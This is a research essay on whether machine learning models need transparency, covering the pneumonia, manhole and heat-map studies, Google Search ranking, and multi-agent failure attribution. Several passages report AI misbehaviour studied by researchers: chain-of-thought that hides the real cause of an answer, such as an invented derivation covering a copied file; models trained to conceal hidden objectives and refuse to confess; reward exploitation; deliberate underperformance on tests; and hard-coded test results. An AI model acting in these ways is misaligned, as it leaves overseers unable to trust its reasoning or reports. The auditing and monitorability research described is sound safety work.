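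Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had accidentally let automated graders see the reasoning of models in training. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer, from an independent AI safety organisation, mostly agreed. The damage may therefore depend on what the grader rewards and how strongly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that a developer who uses one model's reasoning to start training the next could pass on the first model's misleading habits.

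Developers may be able to undo some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which for a given prompt is

uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning.

If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer with 90 percent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits. The method needs no monitor, so it avoids rewarding a model for fooling one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had made less informative on purpose, including one trained against a monitor. But a reader can sometimes predict an answer from text that doesn't give the real reason for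 it. The invented derivation, for example, would let a reader predict the answer perfectly, though it never mentions the copied file.

### How this differs from the cost of a transparent architecture

A more transparent architecture requires extra computation up front, and some designs need 8 to 1,000 times as much. Readable reasoning takes no extra effort to obtain, because models have already learned to solve problems using text, but preserving it requires sacrifices. A developer might have to run a smaller model for longer, do without recurrent depth, or leave bad reasoning unpenalised. These sacrifices are likely to grow as models improve, because the text is informative partly because models are limited in what they can do without it. Developers have no comparable option for dealing with falling perplexity, since they could avoid it only by giving up better prediction.

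The loss of this kind of transparency is also harder to notice, because written reasoning can remain fluent after it has stopped reflecting what the model does. In a sparse model, researchers trace connections that are part of the computation, and a circuit with thousands of them is plainly hard to read. Google could detect the change in its training run because the solutions contained independent signs of shortcuts, which would not have been evident from the reasoning alone.

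## Debuggability: finding and repairing a fault in a model

Premise 2 of the argument holds that people need transparency mainly for debugging. It assumes that looking inside a model helps people debug it, which is true in some well-known cases but has often failed to show up in experiments. Debuggability depends on how readily people can carry out five steps:

1. *Notice* that the model is doing something wrong.
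2. *Locate* the responsible part of the data, the code or the model, which is harder when the fault could lie in any of several connected components.
3. *Explain* how that part produces the fault.
4. *Repair* it.
5. *Confirm* that the repair worked and that nothing else broke.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that separates these steps. Many police departments use a model to predict which officers are at risk of misconduct or unjustified force, so that supervisors can offer counselling or change their duties. A department usually rules on whether an incident was unjustified long after it happened. If developers train the model on complete incident records, it can learn from those later rulings, which won't exist yet when the department needs a prediction. Developers call this mistake data leakage.

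An ordinary test would not reveal the leak, because the held-out records contain the later rulings too. The score would look excellent, perhaps suspiciously so. A list of the inputs that most affect the predictions would help developers locate the fault, since case status would rank far too high. To explain the fault, they would check the logs, not the model, to see when clerks filled in that field. They would then remove the later entries, retrain, and test the new model on records as they stood on some past date. Transparency helps developers locate the fault and perhaps detect it, but explaining and repairing it require logs, data inspection and retraining.

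### The pneumonia model

The standard example of a readable model exposing a fault comes from a mid-1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisited. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, their AUC (the ranking score from the Danish admissions study) was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02.

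The researchers also tried a less accurate system that learns rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

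The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They could remove the asthma input, retrain without asthmatic patients, or change those patients' recorded outcomes. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive treatment. The project instead used logistic regression, which had the asthma fault too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

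In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which has 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest | no | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.849 |
| Additive model, one curve per input | yes | 0.854 |
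| Additive model with ten pairs of inputs added | yes | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the most accurate model in the table is also readable. Caruana and colleagues did not retrain a neural network, but if one kept its earlier lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, it would score about 0.86, roughly the same as the best additive model.

That model consists of 56 graphs, one for each input and each of the ten pairs. Each graph gives a patient a number of points, and the model adds these to a constant and converts the total into a probability:

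probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 percent, and one extra point raises this to about 23 percent. The asthma graph has only two values, and the value for "yes" is negative, so a doctor looking through the graphs would almost certainly notice it. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the model by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma adds points. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

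Deleting the asthma term probably leaves asthmatics with too low a predicted risk, since the model then treats them like patients without asthma. Few asthmatics went without intensive care, so the right number of points cannot be estimated from the data, and a doctor has to choose it. The test data cannot be used to confirm the repair either, because asthmatics in the test set received the same care as those in the training set. A correct repair would therefore probably lower the AUC.

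The graphs also revealed faults that the 1990s rules had not. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to reduce the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. An odd shape in the heart rate graph led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's team believes the old neural network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease, without anyone knowing.

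Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what people use the model for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model works well for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Asthmatics do die less often under that care. Nobody could tell from the graphs alone which version is correct.

The researchers could very likely have exposed the fault without reading the network, by changing "asthma" from "no" to "yes" in every patient's record and averaging the change in predicted risk. With 46 inputs, they could have run this check on all of them, and on all 1,035 pairs. But in a neural network the effect of asthma can depend on every other input at once, so an average might hide a dangerous pattern confined to, say, young asthmatics with a normal temperature. In the additive model, the effect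 of asthma is the same for everyone unless one of the ten pairs includes it. The 56 graphs are the whole model, so a doctor who has looked at all of them has seen everything it can do, including faults that nobody thought to test for.

### Manholes in New York

A few manholes in New York catch fire or explode each year, usually because the insulation on low-voltage cables has broken down. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, describes a project by Columbia University and the electricity company Con Edison to predict such failures. The records were poor. Much of the information on past events came from dispatchers' shorthand notes, known as trouble tickets, and some of the equipment data dated back to the 1880s.

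Rudin recalls that complex methods never improved on logistic regression. But Con Edison's engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem. Rudin credits this with making the predictions more accurate. The team also built a tool that produced a profile of each manhole. According to Radeva, Rudin and colleagues' *Report cards for manholes* (2009), the tool helped the team remove outliers and inputs that only seemed predictive. AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk Cynthia Rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022) reports that, in a test on unseen data, acting on the top 10 percent of the ranked list could have prevented up to 44 percent of manhole events.

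The 44 percent shows that the finished ranking was useful, but nobody ran the same project with an opaque model, so it is unclear how much the model's readability helped. The engineers contributed mainly by finding faults in the data. A manhole's profile might have helped them do that even if the ranking had come from a black box.

### Whether people catch more mistakes with a clear model

In both of these cases, experts had plenty of time to study the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how ordinary people use a readable model to make decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.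 For the typical apartments, every version gave the same predictions, so only the presentation varied.

Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than participants with the eight-input black box did, although most people would have done better by accepting the predictions they were given.

The model's known weakness was that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two surplus bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price. Participants who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than those who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to the national level.

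Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but essentially vanished when a message warned participants that the combination was unusual. A developer could add the same warning to a black box, because a program can flag unusual inputs without access to the model's inner workings.

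In the same paper, transparency helped the researchers find a weakness in the model. They invented the unusual apartments after reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they remark that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula hindered their participants, who were judging one price at a time rather than looking for a weakness.

### Faults that nobody suspects

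Image classifiers have no short formula to read, so developers often rely on post-hoc explanations such as heat maps. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such explanations revealed faults deliberately introduced into networks. In one test, every bird in the training images was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, so that a network could tell them apart by the background, and the heat maps highlighted the background.

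Heat maps gave people only limited help in finding faults. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds, and to rate each model from 1 (definitely do not sell) to 5 (definitely sell). With heat maps, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the images' backgrounds. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. The heat maps looked much the same whether an image's training label had been right or wrong. Some kinds of heat map did not change when the researchers reset the weights in a network's upper layers.

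A simple test also exposed the background fault without examining the network's internals. When Adebayo and colleagues showed the network skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it matched them to "bird" and "dog" 97 percent of the time. But a developer would run that test only after suspecting that the backgrounds were the problem.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines faults that the developer does not suspect. This later paper, by some of the same researchers, gives the example of a network that learns to estimate age from a hospital's tag because the tag appears on the X-rays of all the youngest children. The researchers asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models on the same five-point scale, but warned only some participants about possible misleading signals. These are the median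 ratings for models that relied on such a signal.

| What participants saw besides the predictions | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only people given both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on something the user has named, such as stripes, so it cannot reveal dependence on a concept nobody has thought of. Heat maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the hospital tag even in networks that did not use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown signals, so the choice of method and measure probably matters.

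Explanations can also change for reasons unrelated to a fault. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) repeatedly trained models on different random samples of the same tabular data and compared which inputs came out as important. The rankings were often unstable, more so than the predictions, and the more accurate models did not have more stable rankings. The study covered decision trees and linear models as well as heat maps. Such instability is expected if many different models fit the data about equally well. It also means that a strange input near the top of a list may be an accident of the sample, so a developer should check whether it is still there after retraining.

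### Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

Developers of language models worry about faults that a model conceals. They study these with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. In Anthropic's blind audit of 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward, and three of four teams discovered it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). In another game that year, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. This result favours examining a model's internals. But four teams are too few to show how much any tool contributed, and teams that know the answer cannot repeat the game.

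Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or a tendency to flatter users. They then trained the versions not to confess. In each run, the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of version and tool set.

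With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools also worked from outside the model. They made the model continue an answer that someone else had begun, write the user's next message, or continue plain text with no conversation around it. When a second language model supplied varied prompts for these tools, the agent succeeded in 52 to 58 percent of runs.

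Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and for these the tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. For models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. When models had been trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. It often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

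Two of the behaviours show how the tools compare. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features related to regulation. Two of the outside tools raised the number to 15. Other models praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed them but treated other people normally. No internal tool helped the agent find this bias. But when the models had to write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the bias in nearly every run.

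Even relevant evidence from inside a model did not always lead the agent to the right answer. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Internal tools did poorly in these tests, but the results are not a fair measure of what such tools could do. Without the second model's prompts, the outside tools were no better than conversation either, so part of their lead came from the engineering that went into using them. A more capable agent might also make better use of internal evidence. The researchers deliberately implanted all of these faults through narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make them easier to find than faults that arise more diffusely,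 and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

### How far transparency and debuggability come apart

An opaque model can still be easy to repair, as the pneumonia network was once its developers knew about asthma. Being able to read the whole apartment formula, on the other hand, did not help its users notice mistakes. These cases suggest that *s*, the first section's symbol for the average benefit per fault of being able to look inside a model, varies enormously. It is close to zero when a fault shows up in the outputs and retraining removes it, but large when the test data contain the same fault as the training data and nobody suspects it, because testing a model's outputs mostly finds what someone has thought to look for.

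A person can find an unsuspected fault by reading a model only if they can read all of it, or at least the part that matters. A doctor can look at 56 graphs, but nobody can read a whole large language model, so auditors have to choose where to look. The bracket-counting circuit shows that choosing where to look can work in a very small language model. Transparency is hardest to replace for finding unsuspected faults, and this kind of debugging is therefore most practical with small models of tabular data, where transparency also sacrifices the least accuracy.

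The model that needs debugging does not have to be the transparent one. In the 1990s, a readable set of rules exposed a fault that the neural network presumably shared, because both had been trained on data from the same patients. A developer could train a readable model only to find problems in the data, then correct the data and deploy a black box. This would avoid most of the loss of accuracy that comes with transparency, but it is not fully reliable. The rules missed the patterns for chest pain and lung disease, and a more flexible model may learn faults that a simpler one cannot represent.

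## Models as parts of larger systems

According to premise 2, people need transparency most when a model is part of a larger system. A simple calculation gives one reason to believe this. Suppose a system has ten components that fail independently, each works 99 percent of the time, and the system fails whenever any of them does. The system then works 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about 90 percent. In 1,000 uses it fails about 96 times, and in about 91 of those cases exactly one component is at fault and someone has to find out which. A single model that worked 99 percent of the time would fail about 10 times, and no one would have to search for the faulty component.

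Embedding a model in a larger system therefore adds faults and makes each one harder to locate, and locating the fault is the second of the five debugging steps. But the calculation doesn't show that anyone needs to see inside the components. A developer who has a record of what each component received and produced, and who can tell whether each output is right, can find the faulty one by checking ten outputs. The case for transparent components depends on how often developers lack such records or cannot judge the outputs.

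### How connected models disturb one another

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) why components that learn from data are hard to isolate from one another. They summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets the weight of each input in relation to the others, so when the values of one input shift, the best weights for all the others may shift too. Adding or removing an input, or changing a training setting, can have the same effect.

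Chains of corrections make this worse. Suppose one team has a model that predicts delivery times in a city, and another team needs predictions for the suburbs. The quickest solution is a small second model that adjusts the output of the first. If the first model's estimates run 10 minutes too long, the second will learn to subtract 10 minutes. When the first team fixes its model, its test scores improve, but the suburban estimates become 10 minutes too short. A system with several stacked corrections can reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one part more accurate makes the whole less accurate.

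A team may not know that another team's model depends on its predictions. Predictions often end up in logs and files that other teams can read, and engineers under deadline pressure use whatever is convenient. Sculley and colleagues call the systems that use predictions in this way undeclared consumers. Two systems can also affect each other without exchanging data. If one chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, an improvement to the first changes what users click on, which changes what the second learns.

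Transparent models would help only a little with such faults. A readable correction model would show the 10-minute deduction, but an engineer would look there only if they already knew about the connection. Most of the remedies that Sculley and colleagues recommend apply at the boundaries between components: restricting who can read a model's output, agreeing on what level of service it will provide, giving other teams a frozen version until they have tested the new one, and raising an alarm when predictions stop matching the frequency of real outcomes. In one of their most expensive examples, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code left in its system rather than an opaque model.

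Sculley and colleagues reported their experience and did not count how often each problem occurs. An experiment on a much smaller system measured some of the same effects.

### Correcting one part of a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three learned components:

1. A detector looks at the image and lists words for what is in it, with a score for each, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
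2. A language model turns the list into 500 likely sentences without seeing the image.
3. A ranker compares the sentences with the image and picks one.

When a caption is wrong, more than one component has often contributed to the error. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a middling score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. All three components had partly failed, whereas the opening calculation assumed that each component either works or fails.

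Nushi and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if a component were better. For 1,000 images, they paid people online to correct the component's output by removing wrong words from the list, deleting sentences that made no sense, or choosing the best of the ranker's top ten captions. They then fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components as usual, and had people judge the final captions.

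| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| The detector's words | 68.0% |
| The language model's sentences | 59.3% |
| The ranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers knew how each part worked, but they wrongly expected improving the detector to matter more than improving the ranker.

Some corrections made captions worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear in glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". With that word removed, the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses such a low probability that it produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's nouns gave satisfactory captions for 69.1 percent of images, but correcting its verbs as well reduced this to 68.0 percent, because the language model could not always form a sensible sentence from the right verb. This difference of 11 images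 in 1,000 could be chance, but the harm is clear in individual cases.

The experiment supports the first half of premise 2, since combining models created faults that testing each model alone would miss. It gives much less support to the idea that the way to fix such faults is to look inside the models. Two of the three components used neural networks, and the researchers located the bottleneck without looking inside any of them. They could do so because people can read a list of words and a list of sentences. Nushi and colleagues state that the method needs separate components with inputs and outputs that people can interpret. The full set of corrections cost $1,850.

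### Google Search

The best-known industrial case for transparent components comes from the U.S. government's antitrust lawsuit against Google. A government exhibit from the 2025 remedies phase, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025, PXR0356), contains notes from a conversation with Hyung-Jin Kim, who worked for many years on how Google ranks web pages. According to the notes, engineers crafted almost every ranking signal by hand so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". The exceptions were two deep-learning systems, RankBrain and DeepRank. Also according to the notes, Microsoft built very complex systems with machine learning, which made them hard to fix and gave Google a big advantage over Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

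A signal is a number that describes a page, or how well it fits a query. One is a count of links from other pages, another is based on the words in the document, and a third is based on how long people stayed on a page after clicking. Most "hand-crafted" signals still involved learning from data. Engineers used regression to fit a curve to data such as clicks and human ratings, and worked out where its thresholds should be. They could then change how the curve treated unusual cases.

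The signals work in stages. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Pandu Nayak, another Google engineer, testifies that a simple query can match as many as 10 million pages. The index supplies tens of thousands of them, the core signals cut these to several hundred, and deep learning then adjusts the scores of those. Some deep-learning systems also help find pages at the start.

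When a result looks wrong, engineers can open an internal debugging window. Nayak demonstrated it in a call recorded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). The window lists the ten results with each one's score on every top-level signal, and an engineer can compare any two results to see where they differ. Each top-level signal combines some of more than 100 raw signals in the form

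signal = w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + …

This is an additive model in which every curve is a logarithm. Doubling a raw signal always changes the total score by the same amount, whatever the other signals are, so an engineer can predict how an adjustment will change that score.

Nayak gave the example of an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked on it. People click on the first result partly because it is first, so the signal would have kept whatever was already on top in place. This is a feedback loop of the sort that Sculley and colleagues described. The signal's definition was simple enough for someone to see the flaw and correct it directly, and an engineer changed the calculation to allow for a link's position.

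The notes need some caution because they are summaries of calls that Google's lawyers attended, not sworn testimony. Google was resisting proposals to make it share data with competitors, so it had reason to stress how much engineering had gone into its signals. The comparison with Microsoft is also second-hand. Nayak, who had never worked at Microsoft, said at the trial that people at Google had heard it used a lot of machine learning. Bing could have trailed Google for many reasons, and the notes contain no measurement of how long either company took to fix a fault.

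Nayak's sworn testimony supports the general point. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* quotes him as saying that it would be risky to hand everything over to a single end-to-end deep learning system, because "it makes it very hard to control".

Google was nevertheless moving towards less transparent methods. It found that it could break DeepRank's output down into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining these with the traditional signals gave better results than before. According to the notes of Kim's call, a related system, eDeepRank, was an attempt to make signals from language models more transparent by splitting them into components. By January 2025, according to the notes of Nayak's call, Google was rethinking its whole search system and giving language models a more prominent role. Hand-crafted signals may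 once have been worth the accuracy lost by using them, but better language models have increased that loss.

Google's signals are unusually simple components. The debugging window shows only the signals' scores, which are enough to locate a fault. To repair the fault by adjusting a curve, engineers have to look inside the signal, but they can read a curve at a glance. Google's practice is good evidence that engineers value many small, readable parts, but weaker evidence about whether they would need to understand one large part.

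### Driving with separate modules or with one network

Engineers have built automated cars in two main ways. In a modular design, a perception module turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planning module chooses a path. In an end-to-end design, one neural network takes in sensor data and produces the path or the steering commands without first producing a list of objects.

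If a car with the modular design brakes hard for a plastic bag, an engineer can replay the recording and read the list of objects that perception produced. If the list shows a small child, the fault is in perception. If it correctly shows a bag, the engineer checks the prediction and then the plan. The engineer can also correct the list and see whether the planner still brakes, which is the kind of substitution that Nushi and colleagues used.

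An end-to-end network has no list to check or correct. The engineer can edit the bag out of the recording to confirm that it caused the braking, collect more recordings of harmless litter, retrain the network and run it through the full set of test drives. This may well fix the fault, but retraining changes the weights that control everything else the car does, so the last debugging step, confirming that nothing else broke, becomes the largest.

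The readable list also limits the planner to what the list's designers thought to include and excludes anything else, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. The captioning system had the same weakness, since its language model did not receive the photograph. An end-to-end network can pass on any information that turns out to be useful. Premise 1 therefore also applies to the whole system, because making the connections between its parts readable restricts the information they can carry.

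A compromise is to train the network to produce a list of objects as an extra output. Engineers can read the list, but its value depends on whether the network computes the driving commands from it. If it does, the list is a bottleneck with the drawback just described. Otherwise, the list is only a post-hoc explanation, and it may correctly show a bag while another part of the network treats the bag as a child.

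The comparison raises a difficulty for premise 2. An end-to-end network is harder to debug than a modular system, because merging the components removes the places where an engineer could check what was happening. Yet the premise implies that the end-to-end network should need less transparency, because it has fewer components.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Many recent systems consist of several agents, which are language models that act in steps and use tools such as a web browser. One agent might plan the work, a second search the web, and a third check the result. The agents communicate mostly in ordinary language, so anyone can read their messages. This should make the systems easy to debug, and researchers have tested whether it does.

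Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such systems to find out which agent caused each one and at which step. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have turned the failure into a success. When a failure has more than one decisive mistake, they blame the earliest.

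Three experts labelled the failures by hand, which took them 84 hours in all, about 27 minutes per failure. They sometimes had to revisit websites to find out whether the information was missing or an agent had overlooked it. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their initial labels. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one reason for the difficulty is that the step where something visibly goes wrong may only be a consequence of an earlier error.

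Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4o, a language model, in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The results are averages over two types of system and over trials with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
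|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

No method was good at identifying both the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o identify the agent, but it then picked the right step less often than random guessing would. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that better accuracy on agents need not mean better accuracy on steps, because an agent may act many times and identifying it is a coarser task. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. They were more useful across many failures of one system, where each correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which is often what a developer needs to know when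 deciding where to spend time.

The scores may have been poor because the logs were incomplete. They recorded each agent's outputs but left out its inputs, such as its instructions and the messages it had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that in at least 21 percent of Zhang and colleagues' cases, even a developer could not reliably assign blame from such a log. They collected 220 new failures with complete records and let an AI agent search them.

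| What the investigating agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| The complete record | 66% | 30% |

Complete records raised the success rate for identifying the faulty step by about three quarters. Letting the investigator also change a suspect step and rerun the system from there raised it slightly further, from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. Rerunning is the only direct test of whether a mistake was decisive, but many methods skip it. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, a language model reads the log and estimates what a correction would have done.

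Even with everything recorded, the investigator named the wrong step about two times in three. Some of these errors reflect the models used, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. *DCFA* (2026) attributes such errors to reliance on the language model's own reasoning, which becomes less accurate on long records, and proposes mapping which steps depend on which before deciding which one is at fault. Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement about the right answer, since Chen and colleagues' human experts often chose different steps when they first labelled the failures independently.

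Blame also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Suppose a search agent invents a fact and a checking agent, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the search agent is responsible because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. A developer settles this by deciding which agent has which job, since even complete knowledge of both agents' weights would not settle it.

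### Whether a larger system needs transparent parts or clear connections

These cases suggest an objection to premise 2. A larger system may need only clear interfaces (agreed formats for the data passed between components), logs of that data, and specifications of what each component should do. Programmers already use sorting routines without reading the code, because they know what a routine should return and can check that it does. On this view, a developer can put a black box inside a component and keep its accuracy, provided that the connections between components are readable.

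Much of the evidence supports this. Nushi and colleagues found the bottleneck in a captioning system by examining its intermediate outputs, and complete records of inputs helped the investigator in Chen and colleagues' study, although nobody examined a model's internals. People who build such systems seem to want similar information. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems. When asked about transparency, some said that developers should see the "inner workings", but the examples were mostly logs, step-by-step traces of messages between agents, and plain statements of what a system cannot do. The sample is small and comes from one company, though the participants had worked with several frameworks.

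The objection is weaker when nobody can write the specification. Anyone can define the correct output of a sorting routine, but Sculley and colleagues observe that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary code, so the contract between two learned components is always incomplete. The delivery model in the earlier example still met its contract after it became more accurate, yet the change broke the model that depended on it. Versioned outputs and tests of the whole system can catch such a fault, but only after someone has discovered the dependency.

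Clear connections between components also help more with locating a fault than with explaining it. If the log shows that a search agent received good instructions and returned an invented fact, the developer knows which component failed but not why. The agent's written reasoning may help, to the extent that it reflects how the agent reached its answer. Often the developer can repair the system without an explanation, by rewriting the instructions, adding a checker or switching to another model. Switching works if a better model is available, and adding a checker works if the checker is reliable.

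These larger systems sometimes include people. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Adaptive systems, machine learning and collaborative AI with Dr. Besmira Nushi* (2019), Nushi said that developers had been optimising AI to "play alone". Someone who makes the final decision with an AI system's help needs to know when that system is likely to be wrong. A good specification could provide some of this information, but Nushi also wanted people to be able to understand how the machine makes a prediction.

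In the first section's formula, embedding a model in a larger system raises *n*, the number of faults, but good records of the connections between parts lower *s*, the average benefit per fault of looking inside the model. The transparency a larger system requires is mainly about how its parts interact. A developer can provide much of it even when the parts are black boxes, but keeping the connections readable may limit what the parts can achieve.

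## Robustness: whether reliability can be known without looking inside

Premise 3 assumes that a system is robust, but a developer who wants to do without transparency also has to know that it is. KataGo, a program released in 2019, plays the board game Go far better than any human. Many players trained with it, and apparently none noticed that it would lose to a strategy too poor to beat most amateurs. Until researchers found that strategy in 2022, KataGo's users had good reason to think it was robust, although it was not.

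If developers could establish robustness by testing a system from outside, they could rely on premise 3 without examining the model. Whether testing can establish this depends mainly on how rare failures have to be and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and that testers run it *n* times without seeing a failure. (Here *n* counts trials, not faults.) The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is small if *p* is large. To get an upper bound on *p* with 95 percent confidence, testers find the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

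(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. Showing that it is probably below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

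| Claim to show with 95 percent confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| A system fails less than once in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses |
| A system fails less than once in a million uses | 3 million uses |
| A car has fewer than 10 fatal crashes per billion miles | 300 million miles |
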